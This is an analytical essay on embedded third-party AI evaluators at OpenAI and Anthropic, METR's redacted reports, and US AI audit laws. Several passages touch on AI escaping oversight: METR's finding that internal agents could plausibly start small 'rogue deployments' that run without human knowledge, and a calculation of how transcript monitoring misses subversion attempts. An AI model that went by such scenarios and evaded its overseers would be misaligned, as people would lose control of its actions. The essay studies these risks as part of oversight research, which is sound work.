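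Narrow access can still produce a good report on a narrow question. If Apollo gets all the relevant records for one training run, it may learn more about that run than a team free to look anywhere in the company. But OpenAI helps decide what counts as relevant, and an evaluator limited to approved staff and materials may never learn of evidence that would have changed its findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

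OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety a month before it announced its assessors. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

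OpenAI disputed their account, saying it was finalising contracts with assessors and was still committed to embedding them. When the terms came out in November, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Both accounts could be largely true. If the employees told evaluators more than company policy allowed, OpenAI could call that mishandling information and the employees could call it helping an investigation. To decide between them, an outsider would need the policy, the messages, and any instructions Korbak had received about dealing with evaluators. OpenAI holds much of this evidence, and publishing it might expose confidential material or invade the employees' privacy.

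Whoever is right, the dismissals make evaluators' work harder. Employees now know that talking to an outsider may get them fired, and they may not know which conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would also help, because the company would not learn who had said what.

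### When access becomes evidence

Brookings, an American think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026. The title is right. Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but several other things have to go well before that evidence supports a finding.

An evaluator's test has to be relevant to the claim being checked. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that AI evaluations often leave unstated. Evaluators assume that they have thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that their tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that they have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and want regulation to make developers state and defend them. Embedded evaluators should also state and defend their assumptions, because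 even deep access does not make up for a badly chosen test.

The evaluator also needs enough time and people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of experience with examination. He was writing about METR, but Apollo is sending the same number of people to OpenAI.

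A rough calculation supports him. Suppose six evaluators each read 100 transcripts of a model's work a day for 20 working days, or 12,000 in total. If one transcript in 100,000 contains an attempt at subversion and they choose what to read at random, they have about an 89% chance of missing every attempt. They could have an AI program search all the transcripts, but they would have to measure how much it misses. They would do better to concentrate on riskier settings, such as agents with access to the company's training code, as long as they choose the settings themselves.

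Good analysis matters as much as good access. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it assesses whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim overall (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). In May 2026, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this (METR 2026). Readers told only that METR agreed would miss the second finding, which is the more useful one.

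Other people should be able to repeat the tests. After Anthropic's announcement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Embedded evaluators' tests are hard to repeat because the evidence stays inside the company. Letting another evaluator, admitted on the same terms, rerun a sample of the work would partly solve this. OpenAI could ask one of the four organisations already on its premises or working with its systems to check a finding by another.

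Common rules for reporting would help readers compare the results. The Canadian government paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) observes that evaluators' disclosure practices vary with their positions and interests, and argues for principles that apply to all of them. Embedded evaluators could list in their reports the materials they asked for and did not get, with the company's reason for each refusal. This would take little work and would quickly show whether one company was refusing more than another.

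Findings also go out of date as models change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Apollo should therefore name the checkpoints each report covers, and OpenAI should not cite those reports to support claims about later checkpoints.

Even a reliable finding may be hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. That assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the embedded evaluators will face the same problem,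 because both companies have kept a right to redact.

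## What the public may see: METR's reports on the companies

A company that gives an evaluator inside access usually keeps the right to remove confidential material before the evaluator publishes its findings. METR opens such reports with a redaction summary, which states whether a company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. In May 2026 METR reported on four AI companies and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November it published a report on Anthropic alone, from which the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

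### One process for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about the AI agents that companies use for their own work. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered the four weeks from 16 February.

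Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which also draws on system cards and other published sources. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed). It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

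The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more independence than under earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some of its evaluations for approval.

The companies still had considerable power. Any of them could have left the pilot before approving the use of its information, and METR had promised not to disclose a withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew after seeing its private report. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, which it admits was a subjective decision. Redactions removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark every removal.

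METR says that it relies on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR still stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes it easier to believe. But the report would be little help to a customer who wanted to know which of the four companies was the most careful.

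### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For the November report, METR asked how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the improvement was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could acquire dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and graded answers. METR also received figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code, and spending on agents. It saw internal surveys on how much AI was helping each team, and documents about research that AI had done by itself.

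METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, excluding the most sensitive ones. It also met often with the two researchers it considered most knowledgeable at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything that was not already public. METR could not overrule a redaction. It could only say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Many of the findings depended on redacted material. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the information.

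The best-known finding in the public version is that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The interval does not cover all the uncertainty, because the estimate varies even more with the choice of method, as Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. After considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The staff who worked on the project did not fully agree, and METR attributes the judgement to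 most of them.

Outsiders could not have produced METR's figure of 1.9, because it depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

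### What the index measures

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI, which curates FrontierMath. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A program then looks for the values that best reproduce the scores the models actually got, using this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

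Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50%. An ability of 150 gives 73%, 160 gives 88% and 170 gives 95%. Each step adds ten points of ability, but the score rises by less each time as it approaches the maximum. The index corrects for this, and it can keep rising after models have saturated one benchmark, as long as it includes harder ones. Anthropic's version presumably works much the same way, with its own choice of tests.

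The 1.9 is the ratio of two speeds on this scale. Thomas gives the example of an index that used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, which doubles its speed. The example is probably close to the real figures, since a reader called dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. But a point on the index is only a convention, so twice as many points a year does not mean twice as many discoveries or twice as much useful work.

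The index also favours tasks that a program or another model can mark. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warns that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further. He argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut problems, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because he thinks the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR thinks the index could also err the other way, since it has sometimes understated the growth in models' real effects.

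METR thinks Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025. If so, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

Readers can test some of this, because METR published the models' index scores. dprkay had Claude redraw the graph in several ways, such as without METR's trend lines or with public models only. METR's data count against the idea that the index rose in a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. But dprkay found that the data fit quite well with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump happens only once, while faster growth keeps adding up. This useful check took one person and an AI model a few hours at most. It was possible only because Anthropic let METR publish those scores.

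### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

An 80% share of the acceleration is not the same as 80% of the progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the contribution of AI, the pace would be

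1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

On these figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). This is a rough calculation, because the effects of the causes may multiply instead of adding up, and staff already used some AI before October 2025.

The public evidence for the 80% figure is thin. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

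A simple model shows how 12 and 1.9 could both be true. Suppose half of the time needed for an advance is people's work and half is waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. If AI makes people 12 times as fast, the advance takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so the company moves only 1.85 times as fast. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real proportion of waiting, so this shows only that the two numbers are compatible.

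The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, explains the acceleration differently. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI assistance, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

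This is a good objection, and METR partly concedes it by saying that other causes mattered in late 2025. If a delayed change of technique explains the doubling, the pace should stay near its new level, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did after 2024. The pace should rise further as the models become better researchers if AI assistance is the cause. METR already had relevant evidence, including historical data on reinforcement learning and algorithmic efficiency, but the public version includes too little of it for readers to decide between the two explanations. They have to take METR's attribution largely on trust.

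Outsiders depend on METR even more when judging what will happen next. METR saw no sign that limits on data, algorithms or compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He still thinks a simple extrapolation puts "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, less than a year away. That forecast assumes there is no important bottleneck, which is the part of METR's reasoning that outsiders can check least.

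### What Anthropic had said in August

METR's access also let it check a statement Anthropic had already made in public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster. But Anthropic did not yet believe that the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

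METR read this report, a private version of it, and other confidential data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's statement may still have been literally true. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved over the same period without AI, while METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to the company's own past progress. On METR's central figures, as worked out above, AI made the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast in October, which is less than twice. Two of the three unreleased models also finished training after the August report came out, so some of the acceleration METR measured was not yet visible when Anthropic wrote that report.

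That does not answer METR's criticism, which was about the overall impression the report gave. A reader in August learned that the company's speed-up was less than twofold, but not that it was approaching twofold. Only someone who had seen both versions could say whether Anthropic had left out an important number, worded its finding too cautiously, or not yet recognised the trend. METR had seen both, but KSL reports that the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. The public therefore does not know how much the report understated the acceleration.

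The figure of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the change rather than extra compute or other inputs.

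The week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. Her reading is reasonable, but the evidence does not prove it. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and the interval extends well to either side. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends heavily on which earlier period counts as the "fastest sustained rate", and on what Anthropic expects, which only Anthropic can say.

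### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended them at more length in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said it was still weighing the arguments. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy.

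The argument about a roadmap is plausible, because a company that learned which training changes had worked best at Anthropic could copy them without repeating the failures. This makes the evidence more like a method for making a pathogen than like OpenAI's unpublished proof, which would harm nobody if published. But Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in secrecy, since it was weeks away from selling its shares to the public in what could be the biggest offering ever. The same redaction can protect both the world and the company's lead, so readers cannot tell which reason applied to a given passage.

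The roadmap argument is also a weaker reason for withholding the full report from a few people than for withholding it from the public. Anthropic could let a government institute or a second evaluator read it under a duty of confidence without helping its rivals. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but thought they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full text.

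METR has handled redactions differently in different reports. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what was missing. Lucas Sato answered for METR with a short list that included parts of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He repeated that none of this had affected the conclusions. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, it read drafts with and without the redactions and commented on Anthropic's decisions about what to remove.

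METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was narrower. Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions, but its report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its own conclusions, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Readers need to know what kind of evidence is missing, whether the conclusions depend on it, and whether the evaluator thinks the company had a good reason to remove it. METR's November report covers much of this in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evaluator's opinion on each major redaction would be especially valuable there, because the evaluator is the only outsider who knows what the company removed.

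### Believing without the evidence

METR acknowledged that the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. It concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Philosophers have long asked when it is rational to rely on an expert in this way.

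John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reasons to believe something without having any of the evidence for it. Suppose a doctor has good evidence for a diagnosis, and the patient has good reason to think so. Hardwig held that the patient then has good reason to believe the diagnosis, even if she could not understand any of the tests. Otherwise, he argued, most of what people believe would be irrational, including much of what scientists believe. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to trust colleagues whose work they could not fully check.

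By this argument, a reader can rationally believe METR without seeing its evidence, but needs good reason to think that METR has strong evidence, understands it, and reports on it honestly. Most readers could not have judged Anthropic's training data anyway, so they lose little directly when the company removes it from the public report.

The public loses a good deal indirectly when Anthropic removes evidence. A physicist who trusts a colleague also knows that other physicists can examine the published data and will gain credit for finding a mistake. This gives the colleague a reason to be careful, and gives everyone else a reason to believe results that nobody has yet refuted. Without the evidence, the few outsiders who could have found an error in METR's reasoning can't check it properly, so their failure to find one gives the public very little reason to believe it.

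Hardwig's argument also leaves the reader to work out whether the expert has good reasons. Alvin Goldman took up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five sources of evidence that a novice could use when two experts disagree and she cannot judge the subject herself: the arguments the experts make, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts' competence (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

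#### Arguments and agreement

Goldman accepted that a novice often cannot tell whether an expert's argument is sound. But the novice can see how two experts respond to each other's objections. If one answers every criticism and the other evades them, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though the first may just have had more practice at debating.

Redaction damages this source most. nostalgebraist has an alternative explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, and METR may have a good answer to it from Anthropic's training records. If that answer depends on redacted material, METR can only say that it has seen reasons to disagree, and readers can't tell whether those reasons are decisive or poor. The debate about the index is easier to judge, because dprkay, Naam and METR can all argue about scores and methods that everyone can see.

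An extra expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if it is at least partly independent, meaning that the expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. The agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong.

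Many informed people accepted METR's findings in November, but most of them could rely only on METR's public report. Cotra is an expert, and her agreement is useful for interpreting Anthropic's policy, but she depended on her colleagues for the hidden evidence. McCandlish had direct knowledge, and he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His support shows that METR did not badly misread the data Anthropic gave it, but he cannot rule out errors in the data, because METR and Anthropic used the same records.

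The researchers on METR's team saw the same evidence but did not all reach the same view. This suggests that they thought for themselves, and it shows that the evidence did not settle the matter. A fuller account of who disagreed, and about what, would have given readers a rough idea of how strong the hidden evidence was without revealing any of it.

#### Credentials and interests

Redacting the evidence in a report does not hide the evaluator's credentials. METR's *Featured Research* page mentions a partnership with the UK's AISI, membership of a consortium run by an American government agency, and technical help to the European AI Office. These bodies have the expertise to notice incompetence, so their willingness to work with METR is some evidence of its competence.

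METR's track record counts for less on this question. METR is best known for measuring what models can do, and other people have repeated much of that work. Estimating how much of a company's progress is due to AI is a new kind of study that needs skill in economics and research management as well as in testing models. METR describes the access it received as unprecedented, so nobody else yet has the experience to judge how well METR used it.

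A reader can also look into METR's interests without seeing Anthropic's data. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its research depends on the model access and free use that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give it. This gives METR a reason not to offend them. METR wrote in the May report that this had led it to contest fewer redactions than it might have.

In November, METR's interests could have biased it in more than one direction. It said that its host's public report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator that wanted to please its host would hesitate to say. This makes excessive deference a less likely explanation for its findings. An organisation that exists to study dangerous AI might also be too ready to find that progress is speeding up. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to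 have set out to confirm what it already believed.

Anthropic's interests are harder to judge. News that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors, but it is awkward given Dario Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. Anthropic also chose what to remove from the report. Even if every remaining sentence is accurate, a report can mislead when the company removes mostly evidence that points one way. METR guarded against this by freely stating its overall conclusions, which Anthropic's redactions did not affect.

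#### Track record

Goldman thought track records were especially useful, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can predict when the next solar eclipse will occur, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomers were right. A novice who has watched several such predictions come true has good reason to believe the next one.

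METR has a short record of this kind. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion. It also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while AI still mainly assisted its human researchers. That admission supports METR's warning better than METR's own later report would.

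Some of the November findings will become easy to check. If Anthropic releases the three models or their close successors, outsiders can test whether their scores match those in METR's graph. By late 2027, anyone will be able to see from public benchmarks whether progress hit an obstacle during the 12 months in which METR had found no sign of one. A continued rise would also make it less likely that a single delayed change of technique explains the acceleration.

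Nobody will ever be able to check the 80% figure this way, because a new model would look the same whoever thought of the ideas behind it. Only the internal records provide evidence on this. Readers therefore have good reason to believe that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, but much less reason to be confident about why.

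## Who licenses and pays the checkers: American laws and proposals

Anthropic decided whether to invite METR in and how much of METR's evidence the public could read. In 2026 American lawmakers began to write rules for both decisions. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, California will keep a register of auditors, and a bill in Congress would license them. Under all three, the company still picks its own auditor and will usually pay for the audit.

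### Illinois requires an audit

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws generally made developers assess their risks and disclose the results, so outsiders had to rely on documents the developers had written.

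The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, less than a day's revenue for a company at the threshold, and $3 million for later ones.

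The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for biological risk before every release, and the test consists of twenty textbook questions. The developer would pass its audit if it always ran the test, even if the auditor thought the test useless. A rival that missed one deadline under a much stricter framework would have a deviation on its record. The law could therefore encourage developers to promise less.

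### California approves auditors but requires no audit

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government has approved to check AI companies' safety measures. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to decide how organisations can gain and lose this status, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result.

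The law states that no company has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. The law will probably mainly help buyers, insurers and courts tell a serious auditor from a bad one. Connecticut's program is also voluntary, and is a pilot.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must first join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants list their certifications, describe their services and explain their procedures, but the state does not test their competence. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from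 taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The signed law bars this only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could seek a job with the company days after signing a favourable report.

The company receives the audit report, but AB 1405 does not require it to publish anything. The agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports it for misconduct, and can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. This depends on someone noticing the misconduct and reporting it, which a company is unlikely to do if the audit report was more favorable than it deserved.

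The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told lawmakers that there are no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and that a register without them would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The comparison is optimistic for now, because accountants audit against agreed rules, which AI auditors mostly lack. But more requirements seem likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

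### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September.

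The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit against its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. A framework that required only twenty textbook questions might therefore pass the audit, but the IVO should reject it.

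"Good enough" means that the developer has reduced catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This test would be very hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such risks precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the verdict would rest largely on the verifier's judgement.

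A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would propose their own tests and methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete, if the verifier lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

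The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems as far as its work reasonably required, and would have to describe any important limits in its report. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to state what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough.

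The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets and material that threatened security, public safety or privacy, but would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it and could read the full text. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic redacted its November report. Under the bill, an official rather than Anthropic would have decided whether those redactions were justified, though the official might still have upheld them because Anthropic could have claimed both trade secrecy and public safety.

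Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misrepresenting their response to its findings. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, a large sum even for a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years. The bill sets no fine for a bad assessment alone, though the regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

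The bill would also stop states from placing new third-party auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on developers. This would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. California's register might partly survive because its duties fall on auditors. One national rule would spare companies from overlapping audits, but states could no longer demand more if the federal system proved weak.

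### Three other ways to organise the work

The FRONTIER Act would create a market of licensed verifiers. Two bodies in American finance could serve as models for other designs. One is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026, and by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing one modelled on FINRA. The other is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. Governments could also expand their own testing institutes. The table shows how each design would work if it followed its model closely.

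| | Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Standards body (like FINRA) | Overseer of auditors (like the PCAOB) | Public institutes (like AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets the minimum; verifiers propose methods | The body, with government approval | The overseer sets rules for auditing; another body sets the rules companies must meet | The institutes |
| Who chooses the checker | The company, from those with a licence | Nobody; the body's own staff examine every member | The company, from registered auditors | The institute decides what to test, if it gets access |
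| Who pays | The company | Members, through fees | The company pays its auditor; a levy funds the overseer | Taxpayers |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Penalties, but few routine findings | The auditor's opinion and part of each inspection of the auditor | Whatever the institute publishes |
| What happens if a company fails | Fines for breaking procedures; suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The auditor reports it; the overseer punishes bad auditors, not companies | Nothing, unless a regulator acts |

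FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it has power because brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, so an expelled firm loses its business. An AI body with voluntary membership could not make that threat, since a company that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them and still fund itself. If three AI companies shared the costs of a standards body equally, each would supply a third of the body's budget. A FINRA for AI would therefore need compulsory membership and a source of money that members could not withdraw.

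The PCAOB lets companies keep their own auditors, but it inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's files to see whether the evidence supported the firm's opinions. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. California's register is much weaker because the state waits for a complaint. A board that inspected an AI auditor's files without warning could catch an undeservedly favourable report that nobody had a reason to complain about. However, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

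Public institutes avoid the problem of fees, but their budgets and priorities can change with the government. Those in Britain and the United States also need companies' consent to get access, while European regulators can demand it. Institutes see much less of how a company behaves than of its models.

### Promises and advertising

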